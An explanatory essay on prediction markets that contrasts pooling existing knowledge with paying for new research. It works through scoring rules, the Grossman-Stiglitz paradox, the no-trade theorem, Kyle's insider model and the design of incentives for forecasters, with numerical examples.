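# Forecasting markets that pay for new evidence and markets that only pool existing beliefs

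## Pooling knowledge and paying for research: the difference

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi, an American exchange, lists such contracts every day on the next day's high temperature in several cities. One might pay out if the high in Chicago is 82 or 83°F. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, says that a trader who puts the probability at *p* should buy when the price is below *p* dollars and sell when it is above. This trading pushes the price towards a level that traders, on balance, no longer want to bet against, so people read a price of 70 cents as a forecast of 70%.

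That reading is an approximation, and economists have argued about how good it is. Maresca (2026) recounts the dispute in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Charles Manski showed in 2006 that when traders hold different beliefs, the price only loosely constrains what their average belief could be. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that, under one common assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each has to bet.

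A price can become more accurate in two ways. In aggregation, trading combines what traders already know into one forecast. In information acquisition, someone spends money, time or effort to learn something they did not know, because they expect to profit by trading on it. Both depend on signals. A signal is any observation that shifts the probability of the outcome, such as a poll, a laboratory test or a consultant's report.

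Markets that pool knowledge and markets that pay for research look alike from the outside. In either, the price may go from 50 cents to 80 and later prove to have moved in the right direction. The payment produced new evidence only if the information wouldn't have existed without it; otherwise, the market pooled what people already knew. This difference matters to anyone putting money into a market, because pooling is fairly cheap (the traders have already borne the cost of learning what they know) and research often isn't.

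### Hayek's argument for pooling

The classic case for aggregation predates the modern prediction market. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of the economy because no planner could gather the facts that a good plan needs, since they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" among separate people. For example, a shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows of temporary opportunities. Little of this knowledge fits into a statistical table, and much of it would be out of date by the time it reached a ministry.

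Prices get around the problem. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises and users all over the world begin to use less of it. Hardly any of them know which happened, and they don't need to. The standard argument for prediction markets applies the same reasoning to events such as elections and product launches. Maresca notes that nearly all research on these markets traces the argument back to Hayek.

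The argument leaves out where the knowledge came from. Hayek wanted to know which system would make fuller use of "existing knowledge", and the people in his essay gain theirs through their work. The shipper knows about the empty holds because he works in shipping, so he never had to decide whether finding out was worth the money. Hayek also set scientific knowledge aside, allowing that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command it. The omission is not a fault in an essay about planning, but it leaves us with no reason to expect that a market will lead anyone to run a survey or an experiment. If nobody has yet found the fact that matters, pooling what everyone knows will not reveal it.

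### How to pay for a forecast

Without a market, a sponsor can seek an honest probability from a single forecaster by promising a payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The obvious rule, paying $1 for each percentage point the forecaster placed on the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the event is 75% likely expects $62.50 from saying so and $75 from claiming to be certain it will happen.

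A proper scoring rule is a payment formula without this flaw: the forecaster expects to earn most by reporting their true probability. Two such rules turn up everywhere. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use this version of the quadratic rule:

payment = 100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²]

Here *r* is the reported probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For someone whose true belief is *p*, the slope of the expected payment is proportional to *p* − *r*. It is positive while the report is too low and negative once the report is too high, so the best report is *p* itself. The logarithmic rule is shorter:

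payment = *a* + *b* log(*q*)

where *q* is the probability that the forecaster gave to whichever outcome occurred, *a* is a fixed fee and *b* sets the stakes.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do research. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. If the payments are read as dollars, an honest report earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns $75 whatever happens. Suppose that the analyst starts out at 50%, does not mind risk, and could do research that would end at either 75% or 25%. The research would raise the expected payment from $75 to $81.25, so it is worth $6.25 to the analyst. If it costs $10, the analyst skips it, truthfully reports 50% and collects $75, and the sponsor has paid for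 an honest forecast without learning anything. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the general point that proper rules are all equally good at rewarding an accurate report of one's belief, but differ in how much they reward the costly work of improving it.

A scoring rule also has trouble with crowds. Ask ten people and the sponsor gets ten probabilities, with no agreed way to turn them into one. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solved this by having the forecasters take turns. A single current probability is always on display, and anyone may change it. At resolution, when the sponsor settles the question, each person receives the score of the probability they entered minus the score of the one they replaced. This is a market scoring rule. In its logarithmic form the payment for a revision, as *A New Understanding of Prediction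 Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) writes it, is

payment = *b* log(*p*′ / *p*)

where *p* is the old probability of the outcome that occurred and *p*′ is the new one.

Suppose *b* = $100, logarithms are natural, and the starting probability is 50%. Ann raises it to 60%, and then Ben raises it to 80%. If the answer is yes, Ann receives $18 and Ben receives $29. If the answer is no, Ann pays $22 and Ben pays $69. The two gains add up to $47, which is what one person would have received for moving the probability from 50% to 80% in one step. The scores in between cancel, so the amount the sponsor pays depends only on the starting and final probabilities, however many people moved it. The number *b* is called the liquidity parameter, and the money the sponsor expects to lose to informed traders is called the subsidy.

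Hanson described the purpose of these markets as getting people to "acquire and reveal" information, but the formula doesn't distinguish between those two tasks. Ben gets the same $29 whether he has known the answer for years or spent the morning finding it out.

### A report that costs $1,000

Suppose a market puts the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question at 50%. A trader can pay $1,000 for a report that points to the right answer 80% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no.

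How far should the report move the trader? Picture a hundred such questions, fifty of which will turn out yes and fifty no. Among the fifty yes questions, the report correctly points to yes in forty. Among the fifty no questions, it wrongly points to yes in ten. So fifty reports point to yes, and forty of those are right, which makes the new probability 80%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, packs the same count into one line:

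(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same arithmetic, a report of "no" lowers the probability to 20%. The probability of the reported answer equals the report's accuracy only because the question began at 50%. If it had begun at 90%, a report of "yes" would have raised it to about 97%, and a report of "no" would have lowered it to about 69%.

The trader doesn't know in advance whether the report's answer will be yes or no, but can profit either way. After a yes, contracts that cost 50 cents are worth 80 cents on average. After a no, the same is true of the opposite contracts, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. The trader therefore expects to gain 30 cents per contract, while a trader without the report would expect to gain nothing. To earn back the $1,000, the trader needs to buy 3,334 contracts at 50 cents. In practice, the price will rise as the trader buys. If the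 trader pays 65 cents on average, the expected gain falls to 15 cents per contract and the number needed doubles to 6,667.

So the trader commissions the report only if trading on it is expected to add more to their profit than the report costs. The report's value to everybody else doesn't affect this decision, so a report that would save a city a million dollars will go unbought if it costs more than the $900 that trading on it would bring in. The trader may also decide against buying the report if other people could work out its finding from the trader's first order, because no contracts would then be left at 50 cents. This problem is the root of the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox.

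### Hard cases

A market can pay a trader a very large sum for information that already existed. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), authorities accuse a Google employee of making more than $1 million on Polymarket, another large exchange, by betting on what people were searching for on Google. Google had the search data whether or not anyone could bet on it. The bets may well have made the prices more accurate, but nobody discovered anything, so this is aggregation and, if the charge is right, insider trading.

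The analyst who rereads public documents is hard to classify. Crosier's weather data show how much such an analyst can gain from careful reading. At the end of its first hour of trading, the Kalshi market's typical error was about 10% below that of the best single public forecast, the US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models. Crosier then built the best weighted combination of all six public forecasts, using only past data to set the weights. Against that combination, the market's lead shrank to 3% at the opening and 4% in the evening. More than half of the market's apparent advantage was therefore available to anyone who combined the published forecasts well. Crosier suggests that live weather observations, which were also public, may account for some of the rest.

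It is unclear whether combining six forecasts produces new evidence, because the forecasts would exist without the market but the combination might not. *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson 1995) gives a clearer example. A researcher runs a regression on the effects of sports and science spending on productivity, finds that the market price is out of line with the result, and profits by trading against an automated market maker. The data may already have been public, but nobody had the result until someone did the work. It seems right to call such an analysis new evidence to the extent that nobody would otherwise have done it, which is a matter of degree. For example, the tenth analyst to read the same filing adds almost no new evidence despite putting in real effort.

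Traders' effort alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a market produces new evidence. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026) model a market in which the traders' combined private information would reveal the truth, but the price can still get stuck at the wrong value. Each trader can buy signals before trading, with more informative signals costing more. Once signals are cheap enough, the price of most kinds of contract converges to the true value. Each trader who buys a signal gains information, but the group learns nothing that its members did not collectively know at the start.

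A survey commissioned by a trader is much closer to the $1,000 report. Nocera's *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win* describes a trader using the name Théo, who approached the polling firm YouGov three weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. Théo suspected that some Trump supporters were avoiding pollsters, and wanted YouGov to ask people in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin how they thought their neighbours would vote. YouGov did not know that its client had already bet $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. After the results came in, Théo raised the bet to $80 million.

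Théo's poll counts as new evidence even though the respondents already had impressions of their neighbours, just as Hayek's shipper already knew about the empty holds. Those impressions were no use to a forecaster until someone paid to collect them. The test has to be whether anyone would have gathered the information without the market, since no survey could count as new if respondents' existing knowledge ruled it out. Théo had no evident use for the poll apart from the bets. He had already bet the first $30 million before the poll, so only the gain on the extra $50 million should be set against its cost, though even a slight edge on that sum would pay for many polls.

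The clearest case of acquisition is a laboratory that runs an experiment, and the best-known example is hypothetical. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, imagines a foundation that wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a subatomic particle. It spends millions subsidising betting markets on the answer rather than picking a researcher. When the market odds that the mass exceeds a certain threshold are about 5%, a laboratory calculates that two researchers could settle the question in three years for about $300,000. It does the work in secret and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. By then the market is at 4%. The laboratory bets against a high mass, pushing the price down to 2.5%, then publishes. It spends some months persuading other physicists, sells as the price reaches 0.7%, and comes away with $400,000. Hanson (1993), in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus*,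 called such a subsidy an information prize, because the first person to bet in the right direction collects it.

The measurement counts as new evidence because nobody in the example would have made it without the foundation's money. The trading record doesn't show whether that is true. If a government grant had already paid for the same experiment, the laboratory could have placed the same bets at the same prices and made the same $400,000, and the foundation would have paid for a measurement that was going to be made anyway.

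## Why a fully informative price pays nobody to investigate

The trader who buys the $1,000 report wastes the money if everyone else can work out its answer from the price. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built an argument on this difficulty. It runs as follows:

1. Learning a fact costs an amount *c*.
2. The people who pay for the fact trade on it, and the price moves until anyone can infer the fact from it.
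3. People who didn't pay can then trade just as well as people who did, and they have saved *c*.
4. Everyone who was paying notices this and stops.
5. The price now contains no information, so a single person who pays *c* can trade against people who know less. If *c* is not too high this is profitable, and somebody starts paying again.

Economists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody in it wants to change what they are doing. A market with a fully informative price has no equilibrium, because anyone paying to investigate wants to stop, but once nobody is investigating, somebody wants to start.

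The argument also relies on traders being small. Each buyer of information assumes that the price would be just as informative without them, and the lone buyer at the end assumes that their own orders won't reveal what they know. These assumptions are reasonable for one of ten thousand shareholders, but much less so for someone who has commissioned a poll and is about to bet $50 million on it.

Grossman and Stiglitz were criticizing the efficient-market hypothesis, which in Eugene Fama's version holds that prices "fully reflect all available information". They agreed that prices could do this if information were free. But they argued that prices could do this only if information were free, which the hypothesis's defenders had missed, and that prices are of little use when everyone can learn everything at no cost.

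### How informative the price can get

Grossman and Stiglitz then asked how much a price can reveal if it reveals less than everything. Their model has two assets. One is safe and, to keep the formulas short, pays back exactly what it cost. The other is risky, and each unit pays

*u* = θ + ε

where θ is the part of the payoff that research can uncover, at a cost of *c*, and ε is the part that nobody can know in advance. A share λ of the traders pay to learn θ. All traders dislike risk to the same degree, which the number *a* measures. The higher *a* is, the less they will bet on a given piece of knowledge: an informed trader facing a price *P* holds (θ − *P*) / (*a* Var ε) units, where Var ε is the variance of the unknowable part.

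The other traders see only the price, though they have learned from long experience how prices relate to payoffs. They can't infer θ exactly from the price, because the supply of the risky asset, *x*, also varies at random and they can't see it. A high price may mean that θ is high or that few units are on sale. A forecasting market has no fixed stock of contracts, so noise traders, who trade for reasons other than information, are what make its price harder to interpret. An onlooker can't tell whether a burst of buying comes from a candidate's loyal supporters or from people who have seen a new poll.

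Watching the price turns out to be equivalent to watching

θ − (*a* Var ε / λ) × (*x* − average *x*)

which is θ plus an error. The error shrinks as λ rises, because more of the movement in the price then comes from θ. The squared correlation between the price and θ, written ρ², measures how much the price reveals. It is 0 when the price has nothing to do with θ, and 1 when the price gives θ away completely.

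People keep paying for θ until informed and uninformed traders are equally well off. Translated into money, this condition is

*c* = (1 / 2*a*) × ln[1 + *n*(1 − ρ²)]

where *n* = Var θ / Var ε compares what research can uncover with what it can't. The right-hand side is what θ is worth to a trader who can already see the price, and it falls to zero as ρ² approaches 1. Rearranging gives the main result:

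1 − ρ² = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

The left-hand side is how far the price falls short of being fully informative. It depends on the cost of research, how much traders dislike risk, and how good the research is. The formula holds whenever some traders pay for research and others don't.

If *a* = 1, *c* = 0.1, and θ and ε each have a variance of 1, then *n* = 1, the shortfall is e^0.2 − 1 = 0.22, and ρ² is about 0.78. The table shows the same example for two amounts of random supply.

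| Share of traders who pay (λ) | ρ² if supply has a standard deviation of 0.2 | Worth of knowing θ | ρ² if supply has a standard deviation of 0.4 | Worth of knowing θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

With a standard deviation of 0.2, knowing θ is worth 0.35 when nobody else knows it, so traders start paying the 0.1 it costs. Once 37.5% of them have paid, the price reveals so much that knowing θ is worth only 0.10, and nobody else pays. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.4 makes it harder to infer θ from the price, so traders keep paying until 75% of them know θ. The price is then exactly as informative as it was in the first case.

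In this model, adding a crowd of casual bettors therefore doesn't sharpen the forecast. Doubling the noise from their trading makes twice as much research profitable, but the extra noise hides everything the extra research would have revealed. The extra research doesn't produce new information anyway, because every informed trader learns the same θ.

The result holds even without the duplication. *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets* (García and Urošević, 2011) gives each paying trader a separate observation with its own independent error, as if each had run a separate survey. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the price still doesn't depend on the amount of noise. In this model the noise traders do pay for new evidence, in the sense of observations nobody would otherwise have made, but a person who reads the price learns no more from it.

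García and Urošević showed that traders too small to move the price will keep paying for research in a growing market only if noise grows too. If noise traders act independently, a hundred times as many traders produce about ten times as much noise, which supports ten times as many informed traders. Informed traders become a tiny share of the market, but there are enough of them that each is too small to move the price. If the noise stays the same size as the market grows, only a handful of traders ever pay for research, and each is big enough to move the price.

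In the numerical example, more noise leaves the price equally informative only until the standard deviation of supply reaches about 0.53. At that point everyone is informed, and further noise makes the price less informative. Even a trader who would be the only one to know θ would still face the risk in ε, so they would bet cautiously and pay at most 0.35 to learn θ. Research that costs more than this never happens, however much noise there is. Cheaper research or less risk-averse traders make the price more informative, and halving either *c* or *a* raises ρ² from 0.78 to 0.89.

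As the noise shrinks towards zero, the share of traders who pay for θ shrinks with it, and ρ² stays at 0.78. At exactly zero noise the original paradox returns, because θ costs 0.10 and is worth 0.35 while nobody knows it, but nothing once anybody does. Grossman and Stiglitz thought that real markets would close before the noise reached zero, because running a market costs money and the volume of trade also falls to zero.

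Opening more markets can bring prices closer to being fully informative. Grossman and Stiglitz considered adding a contract that pays 1 if the asset's return, *u*, is above its average and 0 otherwise, as a forecasting exchange might list. Under weak assumptions, onlookers could infer θ from the two prices together, so nobody could recover the cost of learning it.

### Who loses the money?

This model takes the random supply as given. In a real market, somebody has to sell the informed trader contracts for 50 cents that are worth 80. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) showed in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that nobody would do so under fairly general conditions.

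Their theorem assumes that traders have already made every trade they want for reasons such as insurance, and that each then receives some private information. None of them enjoys risk, and they agree about how to interpret evidence, though they may have started with different opinions about the event itself. It is also common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions no trade can leave anyone better off, and if the traders dislike risk even slightly, they will not trade at all.

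Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two people, here called Ann and Ben, consider a $1 bet at even odds. Ann wins if the answer to some question is yes, and Ben wins if it is no. A test has produced a result between 1 and 5, but each of them has only partial information about it. The table shows how a hundred such cases would divide.

| Test result | Cases where the answer is yes | Cases where it is no | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
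|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the result is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and in 20 of those 30 cases the answer is yes. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, and in 20 of those 30 cases the answer is no. Each sees a two-thirds chance of winning, so if they are naive, they agree to bet.

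Ann and Ben can also reason about each other's choices. Ben would refuse if he knew the result was 1, because then the answer is usually yes. So if Ann knew that the result was 1 or 2 and Ben accepted, she could conclude that it was 2, which is bad for her, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben would refuse if he knew that it was 4 or 5, since Ann's acceptance would rule out 5 and leave him with a 4. Ann knows that the result is 3 or 4, and Ben would have refused a 4, so she can conclude from his acceptance that it is 3. Her chance of winning is then exactly one half, and she no longer expects a profit. Milgrom and Stokey report that Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark about never joining a club that would have him as a member.

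The theorem has worse implications for research than the paradox does. Milgrom and Stokey argued that even a small trader's attempt to profit from new information puts that information into the price. They also proved that an equilibrium always exists in which price changes reveal everything the traders collectively know without any trade, so the traders would earn nothing from their information.

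Milgrom and Stokey themselves asked how information could get into the price if nobody trades, and answered that only a model of how prices form could settle the question. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) makes the sharper objection that the theorem avoids the problem by assuming that all traders can calculate the equilibrium price for themselves. This is a good objection to the theorem as a description of markets, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of betting, which is what matters for funding research.

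A bet only moves money from one person to another, so whatever a researcher earns by trading, someone else loses. Théo's winnings on the 2024 election came from people who took the other side. The theorem implies that these people can't all have been rational traders who bet only for profit and agreed with him on how to interpret the evidence. Anyone planning to rely on a market to fund research therefore first needs to know who will lose the money and why they will keep betting.

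People might trade with someone better informed for several reasons. Some bet for fun or out of loyalty. Others want insurance: a farmer may knowingly overpay for drought contracts because they pay out when the crop fails. Two analysts who each think their own polling method is better will also trade with each other, and at least one of them is wrong. In *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade*, newer traders enter unprofitable trades and so look like noise traders to anyone who observes a single period. Bond and Eraslan (2010), in *Information-based trade*, found another exception for assets whose payoff depends on what the eventual owner does with them. This might apply to a company, but a forecasting contract normally pays the same amount whoever holds it. The last possibility is a sponsor who deliberately loses money.

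### A researcher who hides in the crowd

The small traders in the paradox ignore their own effect on the price. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) replaces them with one large trader who takes that effect into account. This insider alone knows what an asset is worth, and doesn't mind risk. Noise traders buy or sell a random quantity. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total, so on average they break even. They can't tell the insider's orders from the noise, but a very large order would reveal too much of what the insider knows, so the insider trades less.

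If there is only one round of trading, half of the insider's information reaches the price. The insider's expected profit is

½ × σ_v × σ_u

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value, as the market makers see it beforehand, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The $1,000 report shows what this involves. It moves the value of a contract 30 cents up or down, so σ_v is $0.30, and the noise traders' orders need a standard deviation of about 6,667 contracts for the insider to recover the $1,000. The insider then buys about 6,667 contracts and pushes the price from 50 to 65 cents on average. (Kyle assumed that values follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough fit for a report with two possible answers.)

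With many rounds of trading, the insider can spread the orders out. In the limit of continuous trading, information enters the price at a steady rate until the price reflects all of it at the close. The insider's expected profit is double the single-round figure, and noise traders lose exactly that amount. So trading profits can pay for the research even if the price ends up fully informative, as long as the price adjusts gradually. The paradox depended on everyone being able to read the fact from the price before the person who paid for it had finished trading.

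Doubling the noise leaves the informativeness of the price unchanged in Kyle's model too, but there one insider bets twice as much on the fact, rather than twice as many people paying for it. This difference matters for expensive research. Grossman and Stiglitz's cautious traders would never pay more than 0.35 for θ in the example above, whereas the profit of Kyle's insider grows with the noise without limit, so with enough noise it could cover the cost of a clinical trial.

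That conclusion assumes a single insider who is indifferent to risk. A second trader with the same report would have a strong incentive to trade first, and a trader who worries about where the price might go tomorrow will trade more today. The conclusion also assumes that noise traders keep trading at random whatever the price does. *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (Noh, 2026) lets them react to the price. When the reaction is weak, the equilibrium is close to Kyle's, but a strong reaction can produce several equilibria, which makes it hard to say what the insider would earn.

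Other economists have tried to do without noise traders. Muendler (2007), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that investors may still pay for information when the price reveals everything, as long as there are finitely many of them. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, objects that investors in this kind of model behave inconsistently, because they consider their effect on the price when they decide how much to learn but ignore it when they trade.

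Vives's own solution is to let traders value the asset partly for private reasons. For example, a bank bidding for cash at a central-bank auction considers its own shortage as well as the going rate. It learns about both from its research, which the price alone can't replace. However, the incentive to do research weakens as traders' valuations become more alike, and holders of a forecasting contract all value it for the same dollar payout. Vives finds that traders buy information only if the correlation between their valuations is below a limit. That limit is higher when the first small gain in precision costs less, but even if that gain is free, the valuations have to differ at least slightly.

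### A price that stays wrong by just enough

The cost of that first sliver also decides the outcome in *Information Aggregation in Auctions with Costly Information* by Atakan and Ekmekci (2023). They study a very large auction of identical objects, which are equally likely to be all worth 1 or all worth 0. There are more bidders than objects, each bidder can use only one, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. Before bidding, anyone may buy a report from a menu. They define a report's accuracy as the chance that it is encouraging when the objects are worth 1, minus the chance that it is encouraging when they are worth 0. The report that is right 80% of the time has an accuracy of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

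Suppose that the price averages 1 − *g* when the objects are worth 1 and *g* when they are worth 0. A bidder who wins after an encouraging report gains *g* in the good case and loses *g* in the bad one. The two cases are equally likely, so the report brings in ½ × *g* × accuracy. If this exceeds the report's cost, more people buy reports and *g* shrinks. If it falls short, people stop buying and *g* grows. It settles at

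*g* = 2 × (cost / accuracy)

for whichever report on the menu has the lowest ratio of cost to accuracy. Atakan and Ekmekci measure the gap between price and value on a scale that halves this figure, so in their terms the gap converges to the ratio itself. The price reveals the truth only if the lowest ratio is zero.

If each object is a bundle of 10,000 contracts, the $1,000 report costs a tenth of what the bundle can pay, and the ratio is 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17. The price then averages 67 cents per contract when the answer is yes and 33 cents when it is no. With bundles of 100,000, the averages are 97 cents and 3 cents. With bundles of 6,667 or fewer, the ratio is at least a quarter, nobody buys the report, and the price stays at 50 cents. The outcome depends on how much each researcher can stake relative to the cost of the research. Here the stake is limited to one bundle each, whereas in Grossman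 and Stiglitz's model risk aversion limited it.

In this auction, uninformed bidders take the place of noise traders and blur the price just enough to keep research worthwhile. Someone who could see every bid would know what the objects were worth, but the price alone doesn't reveal it. The uninformed bidders don't pay for the research, because they can always bid zero and lose nothing. The seller must therefore bear the cost, by receiving slightly less on average than the objects are worth, whereas a market where people bet against each other has no seller to bear it.

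The ratio of cost to accuracy can be zero only if the menu includes ever smaller reports whose cost falls faster than their accuracy. Suppose a report that moves a bidder from 50% to either 60% or 40% costs 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.05. If a report that moves the bidder by only one percentage point costs 0.0001, its accuracy is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.005. Still smaller reports can bring the ratio as close to zero as one likes. Each bidder then buys a vanishingly small amount of information, and the auction combines what they buy into a price that reveals the truth.

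In Galanis and Mikhalishchev's theoretical model, most prices reach the truth even without noise traders and while signals still cost something. A small fall in that cost can be enough for a stuck price to reach the truth. The exceptions include yes/no contracts on events that can happen in at least two ways and fail to happen in at least two. When the price of such a contract is already near 0 or 1, correcting it may earn a trader less than even a cheap signal costs. *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2018) found that prices failed to aggregate the information in laboratory markets where traders had to buy their signals.

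Both of these hopeful results apply better to reading than to experiments. An analyst can spend ten more minutes on a filing and become slightly better informed. Galanis and Mikhalishchev's traders need even less, since together they already hold the whole answer. But much new evidence can't be gathered in small amounts. The neutrino laboratory in Hanson's example could either spend $300,000 over three years or learn nothing about the mass, so its lowest ratio of cost to accuracy is well above zero.

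## How much one forecaster must be paid to do the research

Most of the problems in the last section came from other traders, who either read the researcher's finding from the price or refused to bet against someone better informed. A sponsor who hires a single forecaster and pays them privately avoids both problems, because no price reveals the finding and the sponsor has already agreed to be the one who loses money. But the sponsor may have to offer far more than the research costs. To get someone to buy the $1,000 report, a sponsor using the quadratic scoring rule has to offer up to about $11,100.

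The payment rule has to make it worthwhile for the forecaster to do the research and then report their true probability. A proper scoring rule guarantees only honest reporting, so the analyst in the first section could skip the $10 research and truthfully report 50%.

### The acquisition incentive

Suppose a forecaster's probability of "yes" is *p*, and *G*(*p*) is the payment they expect if they state it honestly. Each possible forecast is a bet that pays one amount after a yes and another after a no, so its expected payment is a straight line when plotted against *p*. Under a proper rule, an honest forecast is the best bet available at each *p*, so *G* always follows the highest of these lines. Such a curve is convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards.

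*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to John McCarthy, who published it in 1956. Any convex curve can also be used to design a proper rule. The curve's tangent at *r* gives the payments for a forecast of *r*. The tangent's height at *p* = 1 is the payment after a yes, and its height at *p* = 0 is the payment after a no.

Before doing any research, the forecaster expects *G*(*p*). Afterwards they will hold some new belief *q* and expect *G*(*q*). They can't know in advance which *q* they will end up with, but the possible values must average out to *p*, because anyone who expected to become more confident on average should be more confident already. The acquisition incentive is the rise in the expected payment:

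acquisition incentive = average of *G*(*q*) − *G*(*p*)

A forecaster who doesn't mind risk does the research if this exceeds its cost.

If *G* is a straight line, as it is for a flat fee, the average of *G*(*q*) equals *G*(*p*) and the incentive is zero. The more *G* curves upwards between the possible new beliefs, the further the average lies above *G*(*p*). This difference is the forecaster's average gain from switching to a bet that suits their new belief. On a straight stretch of *G*, the old bet is still the best one, so switching gains them nothing.

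For a quadratic rule that pays *A* × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²], the curve is

*G*(*p*) = *A* × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]

and the acquisition incentive works out at *A* times the average squared change in belief.

### Two ways to pay for the $1,000 report

The report moves a forecaster from 50% to either 80% or 20%. The change is 0.3 either way, so the quadratic rule gives an incentive of 0.3² × *A*, or 0.09*A*. To cover $1,000, *A* must be at least $11,111.

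Under a cruder rule, the sponsor pays *B* if the forecaster's probability is on the correct side of 50%, and nothing otherwise. The report raises the forecaster's chance of winning from 50%, by guessing, to 80%. The incentive is therefore 0.3*B*, so *B* need only be $3,333. The curve here is *G*(*p*) = *B* × max(*p*, 1 − *p*), a V whose only curvature is the kink at 50%, where the forecaster starts.

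| | Quadratic rule (*A* = $11,111) | Kinked rule (*B* = $3,333) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the report was right | $10,667 | $3,333 |
| Payment if the report was wrong | $4,000 | $0 |
| Average payment with the report | $9,333 | $2,667 |
| Average payment without it | $8,333 | $1,667 |
| Acquisition incentive | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The quadratic rule is expensive mainly because it pays $8,333 to anyone who forecasts 50% without doing any research. The sponsor could recover this money with an entry fee, which lowers every payment equally and so doesn't change the incentive. But then a forecaster who bought the report and was unlucky would lose $4,333 on top of the $1,000 the report cost. Under the kinked rule, a fee of $1,667 is enough. The forecaster pays $1,667 and gets back $3,333 if they are right, which is the same as buying 3,333 contracts from the sponsor at 50 cents each.

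Many forecasters can't or won't risk their own money. To get one of them to buy a report that costs $1,000, the sponsor has to pay $2,667 on average, even with the kinked rule. If the sponsor could check that the forecaster had bought the report, it could just reimburse the $1,000, so it pays the other $1,667 because it can't check.

Under the kinked rule, however, the sponsor doesn't learn the forecaster's exact probability. Liu and Saona point out that someone who believes 75% earns the same by stating 60%, 75% or 90%. This does no harm if the sponsor already knows that the report is right 80% of the time. It matters a good deal if the research might turn up anything from a faint hint to near-proof, because the sponsor hears "yes" in both cases.

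Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a stricter rule makes honesty the only best choice again. For example, the sponsor could put 95% of the money on the kinked rule and 5% on the quadratic one, which raises the maximum payment only from $3,333 to about $3,450. But the incentive for precision is weak. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% but reports 60% loses about $7 on average. That is enough if the forecaster has no reason to shade the answer, but probably not otherwise.

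### Why the kink belongs at the starting probability

Li and colleagues came to this problem through teaching, when they found that the classical scoring rules did a poor job of getting students to put real effort into grading each other's work. In their model, the forecaster either does a given piece of research or doesn't, and the sponsor can pay anything from zero up to a fixed cap. The cap is needed because without it the sponsor could buy any amount of effort by raising the stakes.

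They proved that the largest incentive always comes from a V-shaped curve with its kink at the starting probability. The argument is short:

1. Take the curve *G* of any proper rule and mark its height at 0, at the starting probability and at 1.
2. Join the three points with two straight lines. Because *G* is convex, the lines lie on or above it.
3. The average of *G*(*q*) therefore rises or stays the same, while *G*(*p*) doesn't change, so the incentive can't fall. The range of payments doesn't widen either.

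Applying this to the quadratic rule at 50% produces a rule that pays *A* for the right side and *A*/2 for the wrong one. The incentive for the $1,000 report rises from 0.09*A* to 0.15*A*. Since the forecaster always collects at least *A*/2, the sponsor can subtract *A*/2 from both payments and double what remains. This raises the incentive to 0.3*A* without raising the cap.

To set up this rule, the sponsor needs to know the forecaster's initial belief, but not how good the evidence will be. The incentive cannot exceed half the cap, so even research that settles the question requires a cap of at least twice its cost.

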